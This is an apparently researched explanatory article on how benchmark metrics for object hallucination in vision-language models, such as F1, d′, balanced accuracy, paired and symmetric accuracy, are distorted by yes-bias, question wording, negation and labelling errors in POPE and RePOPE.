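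But a model that always answers yes has an F1 of 66.67 under every wording, with a standard deviation of zero. LLaVA was close to being such a model, so its scores had little room to vary. The true negative rates behind them vary a good deal more. Li and colleagues did not publish these rates, but if LLaVA's recall stayed close to 100% throughout, they follow approximately from F1:

| Wording | F1 | Implied true negative rate |
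|---|---|---|
| Is there a … in the image? | 68.65 | 9% |
| Can you see a … in the image? | 67.58 | 4% |
| Does the image contain a …? | 66.83 | 1% |
| Have you noticed a … in the image? | 66.67 | 0% |

With the first wording, LLaVA correctly rejected 136 of 1,500 absent objects, and with the last it rejected almost none. This is a large relative change in the behaviour that POPE is supposed to measure, but F1 changed by only two points. The test is therefore weak evidence of stability across wordings. MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP would have been a better choice because their answers were far from constant.

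In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of text-only language models, changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion (the signal detection measure of the decision threshold) by 0.78 on average, but d′ (the measure of discrimination) by only 0.16. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. If vision-language models behave the same way, rewording a POPE question will mostly change how readily a model answers yes, and any score that depends on the yes-rate will change with it.

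### Separating discrimination from the threshold

As before, d′ is z(H) minus z(F), and c is minus the average of the two. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so a rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 97.7% becomes 2. On the random version of POPE, the calculation for LLaVA and InstructBLIP is:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
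| LLaVA | 0.998 | 0.909 | 2.88 | 1.34 | 1.54 | −2.11 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.939 | 0.165 | 1.55 | −0.98 | 2.52 | −0.29 |

InstructBLIP discriminated better than LLaVA and had a far less extreme threshold. We can estimate how much each difference matters by calculating the models' accuracy with a neutral threshold (c = 0). On a balanced test, this is Φ(d′ ÷ 2), where Φ is the normal distribution function, so a d′ of 1 gives 69% and a d′ of 2 gives 84%. InstructBLIP's d′ gives 90%, close to its actual accuracy of 89%, while LLaVA's gives 78%, well above its actual 54%. On this estimate, LLaVA's threshold accounts for about two thirds of the 34-point gap between the two models.

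The estimate assumes that the evidence for present and for absent objects follows two normal curves of equal width, which nobody can check from yes/no answers alone. LLaVA's three misses add uncertainty. A 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts LLaVA's d′ between roughly 1.2 and 2.0. Even this range assumes that the questions are independent, which they are not, because each image has six.

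The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to replace a rate of x ÷ n with (x + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1), which *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* does for all its rates. The formulas can then be computed, but the results still aren't trustworthy. MultiModal-GPT answered no only once on the random version, about an absent object, which gives it a corrected d′ of 0.31. If that no had been about a present object, its d′ would have been −0.31.

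*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had the same problem with text-only models, which had to distinguish word pairs they had generated from pairs they had read. Every model recognized all of its own pairs, so the differences in d′ came entirely from the false alarm rates. A model could get a high d′ just by rarely labeling pairs as its own. Comparisons among POPE's three collapsed models have the same weakness because their recall was always above 99%.

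The criterion needs careful interpretation even when the rates are moderate. According to *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a criterion estimated from yes/no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so zero does not mean the same thing on different benchmarks. Even within POPE, InstructBLIP's c was −0.29 on the random version and −0.68 on the adversarial one, with the same question template. Its d′ also fell, from 2.52 to 1.64, because the more tempting objects in the adversarial version raised the false alarm rate, which affects both measures.

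A criterion can also reflect a preference for the word "yes" or "no" itself. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* asked text-only models whether using a tool was wise, and then reversed the question by asking, for example, whether it was a mistake. A model that is reluctant to approve the tool should say "no" more often to the original question and "yes" more often to the reversed one, while a model that favours the word "no" should say it more often to both. Four of the 16 models tested this way mainly showed a preference for the word. POPE has no reversed questions, so a low c on POPE may mean that a model needs little evidence to say an object is present or that it favours the word "yes".

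Despite these limits, d′ and the criterion are useful for models with moderate rates. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* showed 18 vision-language models pairs of wildlife photographs and asked whether both showed the same animal. The answer was yes for half of the pairs, so a constant yes had an accuracy of 50%. With randomly chosen pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 55.9% accurate and the much larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was 60.2% accurate. But the smaller model had the higher d′, 0.66 against 0.52, and would have been about 63% accurate with a neutral threshold. The criterion was negative for 17 of the 18 models, so a preference for yes persists on this task in models released after 2023. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna had a d′ of 0 and an accuracy of 50.0% on the randomly chosen pairs, the same scores as a model that always gives the same answer.

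### Balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and Matthews correlation

Three other measures use all four outcomes and assume nothing about normal curves:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate.
- Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for yes and the F1 for no.
- Matthews correlation is the correlation between the given and the correct answers: (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

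A blind guesser that answers yes with probability p has a balanced accuracy of ½[p + (1 − p)], which is 50% for every p and every class balance. Its Matthews correlation is zero because the two products in the numerator cancel. (For a constant answer the denominator is also zero, and the convention is to report 0.) Macro-F1, however, varies with p. On a balanced test it is 50.0 for a coin toss but 33.3 for a constant yes or a constant no, although none of the three uses the image.

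In *M-ArtAgent*, Liu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) included a constant yes among the baselines in a test of whether one artist influenced another. They built the test with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative pairs because earlier tests had unbalanced classes that rewarded yes answers. The constant yes still had an F1 of 66.7, higher than two of the image-based baselines, so F1 still rewards a bias towards yes on the balanced test, although they write that it no longer does. This reward also affects comparisons between informed answers. With a plain prompt, a language model answered yes to 74% of the pairs and had an F1 of 71.0. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it answered yes to 65% and had an F1 of 69.6. Macro-F1 reverses the order (61.8 and 64.2), and Matthews correlation is practically tied (0.319 and 0.314).

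The next table applies all the measures to POPE. The last two rows come from the adversarial questions that Li and colleagues built using SEEM's automatic labels rather than human labels.

| Answers | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yes | 66.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| LLaVA, random | 68.7 | 54.4 | 42.6 | 0.21 | 1.54 | −2.11 |
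| MiniGPT-4, random | 78.9 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0.56 | 1.55 | −0.16 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 89.3 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 0.78 | 2.52 | −0.29 |
| MiniGPT-4, SEEM adversarial | 62.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 0.24 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| InstructBLIP, SEEM adversarial | 72.0 | 62.5 | 57.8 | 0.34 | 1.21 | −1.16 |

On the SEEM questions, MiniGPT-4 was right 62% of the time, but its F1 was four points below that of a constant yes. LLaVA was right 49.8% of the time on the same questions, yet it ranked above MiniGPT-4 with an F1 of 66.4.

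MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP are harder to rank on those questions. InstructBLIP is nine points ahead on F1, level on balanced accuracy and four points behind on macro-F1, yet it has the higher Matthews correlation and twice the d′. It said yes to 71% of the questions about absent objects, against 40% for MiniGPT-4, but it missed only 4% of the present objects, against 36%. For someone using the answers as they are, the better choice depends on which error does more harm. InstructBLIP looks more promising as a model to improve, because its d′ implies an accuracy of about 73% with a neutral threshold, while MiniGPT-4's threshold is already close to neutral. The scores InstructBLIP assigned to "yes" and "no" would show whether changing its threshold achieves that accuracy.

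Balanced accuracy is the simplest way to keep a constant answer from scoring well, and on POPE it equals ordinary accuracy. But it does not show the direction of a bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* describes two language models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples.

A model that always answers yes has 100% recall and a 0% true negative rate, so reporting the two side by side makes a constant yes obvious. The two rates and the number of questions of each kind are enough to calculate every measure in the table. These pooled rates don't show whether the same model can answer yes to one question and no to its closely matched opposite, which paired scoring tests directly.

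## Paired questions that a constant answer cannot pass

In a paired test, each pair has two questions with opposite correct answers, and a model gets credit only for answering both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer gets one question right in each pair, so its accuracy on individual questions is 50% and its paired accuracy is zero.

*NaturalBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pairs two similar images with the same question, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?", where the answer is yes for one image and no for the other. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs two questions about the same image, such as whether a down jacket in a photograph is suitable for cold weather and whether it is suitable for hot weather. Liu and colleagues also kept the image the same, but paired each question with its negation, such as "Is there a chair in the image?"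 and "Is there no chair in the image?" A constant answer fails all three tests, but other ways of answering without the image can pass some of them.

### Counting repeated answers in MME

MME has 14 subtasks, and each image comes with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. Fu and colleagues add ordinary accuracy to "accuracy+", the percentage of images for which both questions are answered correctly, so the maximum is 200 points per subtask. Random guessing scores 75 points on average (50 + 25), while always answering yes scores 50 (50 + 0).

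The two numbers together also show how often a model repeated itself. Let A be the accuracy and P the paired accuracy. Pairs with one correct answer contribute half a point each to the accuracy, so:

A = P + ½ × (share of pairs with one correct answer)

share of pairs with one correct answer = 2(A − P)

If a model answers every question with yes or no and gets exactly one question in a pair right, it has given the same answer to both. On object existence, mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 73.3% and a paired accuracy of 46.7%, so it gave the same answer twice for 16 of the 30 images (53%). On counting and object position, it had an accuracy of 50% and a paired accuracy of 0%, so it gave the same answer twice for every image. PandaGPT also scored 50% and 0% on counting, position, colour and reading text.

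MultiModal-GPT, which answered no only once in 9,000 POPE questions, got both existence questions right for four of MME's 30 images, so it must have answered no at least four times in 60 questions. The difference may arise because MME adds "Please answer yes or no" to each question, or because the two teams used different versions of the model. The model's almost constant yes on POPE was therefore at least partly specific to that set-up.

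A model can still guess from the wording when a benchmark pairs two questions about one image. *NaturalBench* gives an example from MME, where the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is yes 97.5% of the time and the answer to the same question about furniture is always no. A model that has learned this can get both questions right without the image. *NaturalBench* tests how much such patterns help by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers from MME and five other benchmarks, without any images. On the other half, GPT-3.5 did much better than chance, and sometimes as well as a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 that had the images.

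### The same question about two images

If two images have the same question, the wording cannot reveal which one should get a yes. The idea is older than NaturalBench. The makers of VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images, had annotators look through up to 24 similar pictures to find one that changed the answer. The *NaturalBench* team automated most of this work:

1. They searched a collection of captioned photographs for pairs that two image-text matching models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both confused, for example by matching one photograph to the other's caption. This gave about 2,000 pairs.
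2. Annotators removed about 800 pairs in which one caption fitted both photographs.
3. ChatGPT read the two captions and wrote two questions, one with the answer yes for the first image and no for the second, and one with the reverse.
4. Two annotators answered each question while looking at the image, with "Unanswerable" as a third option. A question stayed in only if they agreed on the correct answer.

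Together with a second collection of photographs, this produced 5,800 yes/no and 1,800 multiple-choice items in English. Each item is one question about one image, and each group of four items combines two images with the same two questions. Question accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both images. Image accuracy is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly, and group accuracy is the share of groups for which it answers all four items correctly. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula from the previous section to accuracy and question accuracy. All figures are percentages.

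| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 50 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 59.1 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 78 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 12.7 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 31 |
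| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 25 |
| Humans | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 6 |

InstructBLIP's accuracy was nine points above chance, but its question accuracy was below chance because it gave the same answer for both images more than three quarters of the time. o3, a far better model, still erred mainly by repeating its answer, which it did for 25% of questions. It got both images wrong for only about 1%.

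*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) reports group accuracies of 25.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 32.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL all favoured yes in their errors. After the researchers trained them to prefer correct answers over slightly altered incorrect ones, the models tended to favour no instead. The group accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose by only 0.8 points, so a large change in the yes-rate can come with a very small gain in correct answers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

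NaturalBench tests more than object hallucination. Many of its questions are about comparisons, spatial relations or what people are doing, and a repeated answer may mean only that the model did not detect the difference between two similar photographs. To see how much of the problem was bias, *NaturalBench* compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two possible answers, then set a separate threshold for each question so that the model had to answer differently for the two images. This correction raised question accuracy from 38.6% to 86.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 65.0% to 94.0% for GPT-4o.

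The team concludes that removing bias could greatly improve performance, but these gains overstate the possible improvement. Forcing different answers turns the task into choosing which of two images fits the question better. A random guesser gets that right 50% of the time, compared with 25% on the original measure. In signal detection theory, with two normal curves of equal width, the chance of choosing the right image is Φ(d′ ÷ √2), so 86.2% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.54. A model with that d′ and a neutral threshold would be right about 78% of the time on single images, and right on both images about 61% of the time. On this rough estimate, a neutral threshold accounts for 22 of the 48 points that LLaVA-1.5-13B gained. The rest comes from the requirement that the two answers differ, which, as the team acknowledges, is not available to a model that answers one question about one image.

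### The direction of the errors in HallusionBench

Paired accuracy does not show whether the repeated answer was yes or no. *HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports two measures that do. The benchmark has 1,129 yes/no questions, most of them about images such as charts, maps and optical illusions. Many pairs consist of an original image and a version the team edited to change the correct answer. In one case they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, and GPT-4V still answered as if Delaware were in its usual place.

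The yes percentage difference is the yes-rate minus the share of positive questions, the same quantity as the yes-bias defined earlier. The second measure, which Guan and colleagues call the false positive ratio, is the share of errors that are yes answers. In terms of the four outcomes:

yes percentage difference = (FP − FN) ÷ all questions

share of errors that are yes = FP ÷ (FP + FN)

The second measure shows only the direction of the errors. A model that makes three mistakes in a thousand questions, all of them yes, has a ratio of 1 but hardly any bias. The two measures are linked by the error rate:

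yes percentage difference = error rate × (2 × share of errors that are yes − 1)

LLaVA-1.5 got 53% of the questions wrong, so this gives 0.53 × (2 × 0.75 − 1), or about 0.26, which is the reported value.

| | Accuracy (%) | Yes percentage difference | Share of errors that are yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Flamingo | 38.4 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 43.9 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.9 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
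| Random guessing | 46.0 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4V | 65.3 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 36.9 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| InstructBLIP | 45.3 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

Guan and colleagues treat 0 and 0.5 as the ideal values, but their random guesser got 0.08 and 0.57, much like GPT-4V. If the guesser answered yes about half of the time, then yes was the correct answer to only about 42% of the questions. A constant no would then have been right about 58% of the time, more often than every model they tested except GPT-4V.

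LLaVA-1.5 was slightly more accurate than random guessing overall but did worse on the paired questions. It answered only 10.6% of questions correctly for every version of the image, compared with 15.6% for random guessing. Guan and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to answer yes.

The direction of a model's bias can also change from one benchmark to another. InstructBLIP answered yes too often on POPE and too rarely on HallusionBench. LLaVA-1.5 did the opposite, although the two results come from models of different sizes. The smaller version leaned towards no in Jayakumar and Thilak's run of POPE, and the 13-billion-parameter model in the table leaned towards yes on HallusionBench.

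*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that text-only language models differ in the same way, with some leaning strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. Averaging the accuracy on questions whose answer is yes with the accuracy on questions whose answer is no can hide such a bias, so the paper's baseline is the lower of the two. This is a useful substitute when a benchmark has no paired questions, since a constant answer also scores zero on it. On the random version of POPE, it would give the original LLaVA 9% and InstructBLIP 84%.

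### A question and its negation

Liu and colleagues created their pairs automatically with a method called VHExpansion. They told GPT-4o to replace "a" or "an" with "no" in simple questions, and to put "Is it false" in front of the others. Their metric, symmetric accuracy, is the share of pairs in which a model answers both questions correctly.

A blind guesser's symmetric accuracy is easy to derive. Suppose that it answers yes with probability p to every question, and that its two answers in a pair are independent. If the object is present, it needs a yes and then a no, which has probability p(1 − p). If the object is absent, it needs a no and then a yes, which has probability (1 − p)p. With a share π of positive questions:

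symmetric accuracy = πp(1 − p) + (1 − π)(1 − p)p = p(1 − p)

The score does not depend on the class balance π. It is 25% for a guesser that answers yes at random half the time, about 19% for one that answers yes three quarters of the time, and zero for one that always gives the same answer.

The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results on POPE in percent. They did not report accuracy on negated questions, but it can be calculated from the number each model got wrong.

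| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, negated questions | Symmetric accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.9 | 85.8 | 79.8 |
| Cambrian-1 | 88.7 | 77.3 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 86.0 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 50.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 69.2 | 46.2 | 35.4 |

Cambrian-1 was more accurate than LLaVA-NeXT on the original POPE questions (0.887 to 0.879), but its symmetric accuracy was lower (0.745 to 0.798). Liu and colleagues present this reversal as evidence that accuracy can mislead readers about which model hallucinates more. The models were nearly tied on the original questions, and the reversal comes from the negated ones, where LLaVA-NeXT was more than eight points ahead.

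### Preferring the word "yes" and affirming the object

Liu and colleagues call symmetric accuracy "unbiased", by which they mean that a random guesser's expected score does not depend on the class balance. Their proof is correct, but it assumes that the guesser is equally likely to answer yes to a question and to its negation. Without that assumption, let the probability of yes be p₁ for the original question and p₂ for the negated one. Then:

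symmetric accuracy = πp₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − π)(1 − p₁)p₂

This is independent of π only if p₁ = p₂. A model at the other extreme always affirms the object, answering yes to "Is there a chair?" and no to "Is there no chair?" whatever the image shows (p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0). It gets both questions right when the chair is present and both wrong when it is absent, so its symmetric accuracy is π. On POPE that is 50%, higher than the scores of four of the seven models in the table. On a test with 90% positive questions it would be 90%.

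The same problem affects any blind model that is consistent. If it guesses whether the object is present and answers both questions to match, it gets both right or both wrong. Its symmetric accuracy then equals its ordinary accuracy, which usually depends on the class balance. It would help to average the symmetric accuracies for present and absent objects, because a model that always affirms the object would then score 50% on any test. If the pair instead consists of two images, one with a chair and one without, that model scores zero because it answers yes to both.

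The negated questions are still useful because they separate a preference for the word "yes" from a tendency to say the object is present. These two tendencies look identical on POPE. Survey researchers call the preference for "yes" acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), quoting earlier work, defines it as endorsing any assertion in a question "regardless of its content". The next table shows how the two tendencies, and two problems with negation, would affect the answers to "Is there a chair?" and "Is there no chair?"

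| Behaviour | Chair present | Chair absent | Symmetric accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes chairs and understands negation | yes, no | no, yes | 100% |
| Always answers yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | 0% |
| Always affirms the object | yes, no | yes, no | π |
| Recognizes chairs but overlooks the negation | yes, yes | no, no | 0% |
| Recognizes chairs but answers no to every negated question | yes, no | no, no | π |

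The full pattern of answers distinguishes all five cases, but symmetric accuracy alone does not. A model that ignores the image and one that recognizes every chair can both score zero.

### Whether the model understands the negation

GPT-4o got 86% of the original POPE questions right but only half of the negated ones, and its symmetric accuracy was about half of its ordinary accuracy. A model that recognizes objects well would be expected to get similar scores if it gave the same answer to every negated question or answered them at random, so the totals do not show which GPT-4o did. In either case, its symmetric accuracy does not show that it hallucinates objects more than LLaVA-1.5.

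Part of the difficulty may come from how people answer negative questions in English. Someone who sees no chair can answer "Is there no chair?" with "No, there is no chair", although the test counts only yes as correct. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* considers negative yes/no questions unsuitable for measuring acquiescence, because it is not always clear whether a yes expresses agreement. Four annotators checked a sample of Liu and colleagues' questions and found every negation correct, but a correctly negated question can still have an ambiguous answer. GPT-4o did much better on the negated questions from MMVP, a benchmark about visual details, than on those from POPE. It answered 72% of the negated MMVP questions correctly, compared with 81% of the originals, so its problem on POPE may be the particular wording rather than negation in general.

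Many vision-language models have a more general problem with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned questions such as "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" and offered two answers, labelled with letters. A preference for the word "yes" cannot affect such questions, but the accuracy of 20 models still fell by an average of 29.7 points. The best, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while humans got 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions right. Smaller models often answered as if the negation were not there. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) also found that models often performed at chance level when they had to choose between captions with negations.

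Cambrian-1's lower symmetric accuracy could therefore reflect weaker understanding of negation, a preference for one of the two words, or both. It is not evidence that the model recognizes objects less well than LLaVA-NeXT. Improvements are ambiguous in the same way. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on data that included negated questions, its symmetric accuracy rose sharply, but much of that gain could have come from practice with negation. Asking the same question about two images avoids this problem if the labels for both images are correct.

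## Labelling errors in POPE and how correcting them changed the rankings

POPE takes its reference answers from the COCO annotations, and Neuhaus and Hein checked them for all 500 images. Two people agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each object in the questions. The resulting labels are called RePOPE.

### What the relabelling found

| POPE's answer | Version | Relabelled yes | Relabelled no | Ambiguous |
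|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | all three (same questions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| no | random | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| no | popular | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| no | adversarial | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |
| no | average | 1.7% | 94.0% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels arose because COCO's annotators had mistaken a similar or related object for the one named. They had recorded a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels were for objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. Wrong "no" labels are rarest in the random version, because a category picked at random is unlikely to be in the picture.

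The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle counts as a car. COCO's annotators had labelled such cases inconsistently, so Neuhaus and Hein removed them.

Augustin and colleagues had already made a narrower check, covering only the 137 negative questions to which PaliGemma answered yes. They found that the object was visible in 35 cases and unclear in 31, which left 71 clear errors, just over half of the supposed hallucinations. Even a low rate of wrong labels can account for much of a good model's error count, because the model makes few errors of its own.

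By contrast, a separate re-annotation of COCO's 2017 validation set found 16,219 missing objects, equal to 44% of the original total, but only 254 with the wrong class (0.7%). In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people classify each object in the set's 5,000 images. When they counted only larger objects on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the missing objects fell to 7.3%.

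The two teams disagree partly because they counted different things. If one person in an annotated crowd is left unlabelled, Penquitt and colleagues count a missing object, but the answer to "Is there a person in the image?" stays the same. They count class errors only for objects outlined in both sets of annotations, so they could miss parsley labelled as broccoli. Their annotators also saw a proposed class and tended to accept it for some categories, although a statistical correction reduced this effect. Still, the gap between 9.3% and 0.7% is large, and some of Neuhaus and Hein's corrections probably depend on how strictly one defines a category, since many people would call a scooter a motorcycle.

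### Why the errors favour models that say yes readily

Suppose an image is labelled as containing broccoli, but the plate holds only parsley. A model that correctly answers no gets a false negative, while one that mistakes the parsley for broccoli gets a true positive. If the labels instead omit a person behind glass, a correct yes counts as a hallucination. These opposite effects would roughly cancel if both errors were equally common. But the published counts imply that 139 of the 1,500 positive questions should have been labelled no, while only five negative questions in the random version and 33 in the adversarial version should have been labelled yes.

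Because some of POPE's labels are wrong, a model that judged every clear case correctly would still lose points. Its F1 on the random version would be 95.0 if all its answers to the ambiguous questions matched POPE's labels, and about 86 if none did. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored between 86.9 and 94.7, so F1 on this version cannot distinguish any of them from a model that makes no mistakes on the clear cases.

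Similarly, no model can exceed 90.7% recall without answering yes for some objects that Neuhaus and Hein judged absent. InternVL2.5-26B, an open model with 26 billion parameters, reached 93.5%. It had 98 misses by POPE's labels, of which at most nine were real. Ovis2-4B, a much smaller open model, had 206 misses, of which at most 46 were real. At least 160 of Ovis2-4B's misses were therefore correct answers or unclear cases, compared with at least 89 of InternVL2.5-26B's.

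### From first place to tenth

The next table gives averages over the three versions, with F1, accuracy and yes-rate in percent. "MPO" marks a model with additional preference training.

| Model | POPE rank | F1 | Accuracy | Yes-rate | RePOPE rank | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 54.0 | 10 | 91.3 | 50.7 |
| Ovis2-8B | 2 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 45.5 | 3 | 94.1 | 43.8 |
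| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 46.0 | 1 | 94.2 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 52.2 | 16 | 89.8 | 49.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 11 | 88.8 | 87.6 | 58.3 | 17 | 88.2 | 54.9 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 43.7 | 2 | 94.1 | 42.6 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 41.2 | 4 | 92.9 | 40.6 |

The changes in rank closely follow the yes-rate. All five models that had answered yes to more than half of the POPE questions fell six to ten places, and all six with a yes-rate below 45% rose three to ten places.

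InternVL2.5-26B's first place was doubtful even with the original labels. Its F1 was 0.1 points higher than Ovis2-8B's, but its accuracy was one point lower. It averaged 315 errors per 3,000 questions, while Ovis2-8B averaged 286. InternVL2.5-26B still had the higher F1 because it had 112 more true positives, and F1 does not count true negatives. Its lead also depended on averaging the F1 scores of the three versions. Pooling all 9,000 answers gives an F1 of 89.9 for InternVL2.5-26B and 90.0 for Ovis2-8B.

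Ovis2-4B's first place after the correction also means little, because it made 420 errors on the 8,185 remaining questions, about as many as InternVL2.5-78B (415) and Ovis2-8B (423). These models were already the top three on POPE's adversarial version. InternVL2.5-26B's fall is better supported, since it made 680 errors.

Despite those errors, InternVL2.5-26B is best regarded as level with Ovis2-4B at detecting objects. From the average recall and false alarm rate, its d′ is about 2.6 with POPE's labels and 3.4 with the corrected ones, compared with 2.7 and 3.3 for Ovis2-4B. InternVL2.5-26B has so few real misses that its d′ is imprecise. The models differ in their decision thresholds. After the correction, the criterion moves from −0.2 to −0.6 for InternVL2.5-26B and from +0.2 to almost zero for Ovis2-4B. Ovis2-4B had looked slightly biased towards answering no because POPE counted many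 of its correct no answers as misses.

### Why false positives rose on one version and fell on another

Relabelling removes questions with wrong or ambiguous labels from the set of negative questions and adds questions that were wrongly labelled positive.

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions leaving the negative set | 24 | 105 | 142 |
| Questions joining the negative set | 139 | 139 | 139 |
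| False positives, InternVL2.5-26B | 60 → 111 | 229 → 216 | 361 → 317 |
| False positives, Ovis2-4B | 24 → 49 | 88 → 80 | 146 → 123 |
| False positives, PaliGemma2-3B | 10 → 29 | 46 → 47 | 64 → 57 |

On the random version of POPE, the corrections removed almost no negative questions, and the models had few false positives to begin with. The corrections also added 139 negative questions, which are unusually hard because most involve something that looks like the object in question or is related to it. As a result, the number of false positives nearly doubled for most models.

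In the adversarial version, 142 questions are no longer labelled "no" because the object was in the picture or arguably so. A model is likely to have answered yes to these questions. The counts imply that between 95 and 119 of InternVL2.5-26B's 361 false positives disappeared in this way, while between 51 and 75 new ones appeared.

The new false positives are also more likely to come from visual similarity than from expectations about the scene, so the random version measures confusion between similar-looking objects more than it did before.

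### Class balance after the correction

The corrected set is no longer balanced, because far more positive questions than negative ones changed label or dropped out. Positive questions now make up about 43% of the set overall, and 42% to 44% of each version. A model that always answers yes would now get an F1 of about 60 instead of 66.7, and one that always answers no would get an accuracy of 57%. Neuhaus and Hein therefore warn that raw accuracy on RePOPE should be interpreted with care. InternVL2.5-26B also ranks tenth on balanced accuracy, with 92.6% against 94.9% for Ovis2-4B, so the imbalance did not cause its fall in the rankings.

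The new balance also changes the apparent direction of bias. Most of the 17 models had seemed to lean towards no on POPE, but on RePOPE 11 of them answered yes more often than the correct answers warranted. Relative to the correct share of yes answers, PaliGemma-3B was lowest, at about four points under, and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO was highest, at about 12 points over. On average per version, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO missed fewer than three objects that were present but said yes to 319 that were absent.

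### Later use of the corrected labels

Other researchers have used RePOPE, usually alongside the original labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) list both POPE and RePOPE among their benchmarks in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Model with Depth and Spatial-Aware Key-Value Refinement*. Because RePOPE covers only the COCO images, the overall scores of Chen and colleagues combine results from corrected and uncorrected labels.

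The most informative use comes from Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SpecLook*, who graded the same answers against both label sets. Their system first lets a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answer, and accepts the answer if the model is confident and proposes no region to examine more closely. This happened for 3,899 POPE questions, and 3,491 of the answers were no. POPE's labels made 234 of the accepted answers wrong. RePOPE made 137 of these correct and removed 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors. (Every positive question appears in all three versions, so the 137 probably include many repeats.)

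Wrong labels also made confidence scores look less useful than they were, because a confident, correct answer counted as an error when its label was wrong. Ding and Zhang measured how often their reliability score rated a correct answer above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. With the large model DeepEyes-7B as the second stage, correcting the labels raised this figure from 80.5% to 89.6%. The figure for an earlier, simpler confidence score rose from 44.4% to 55.5%.

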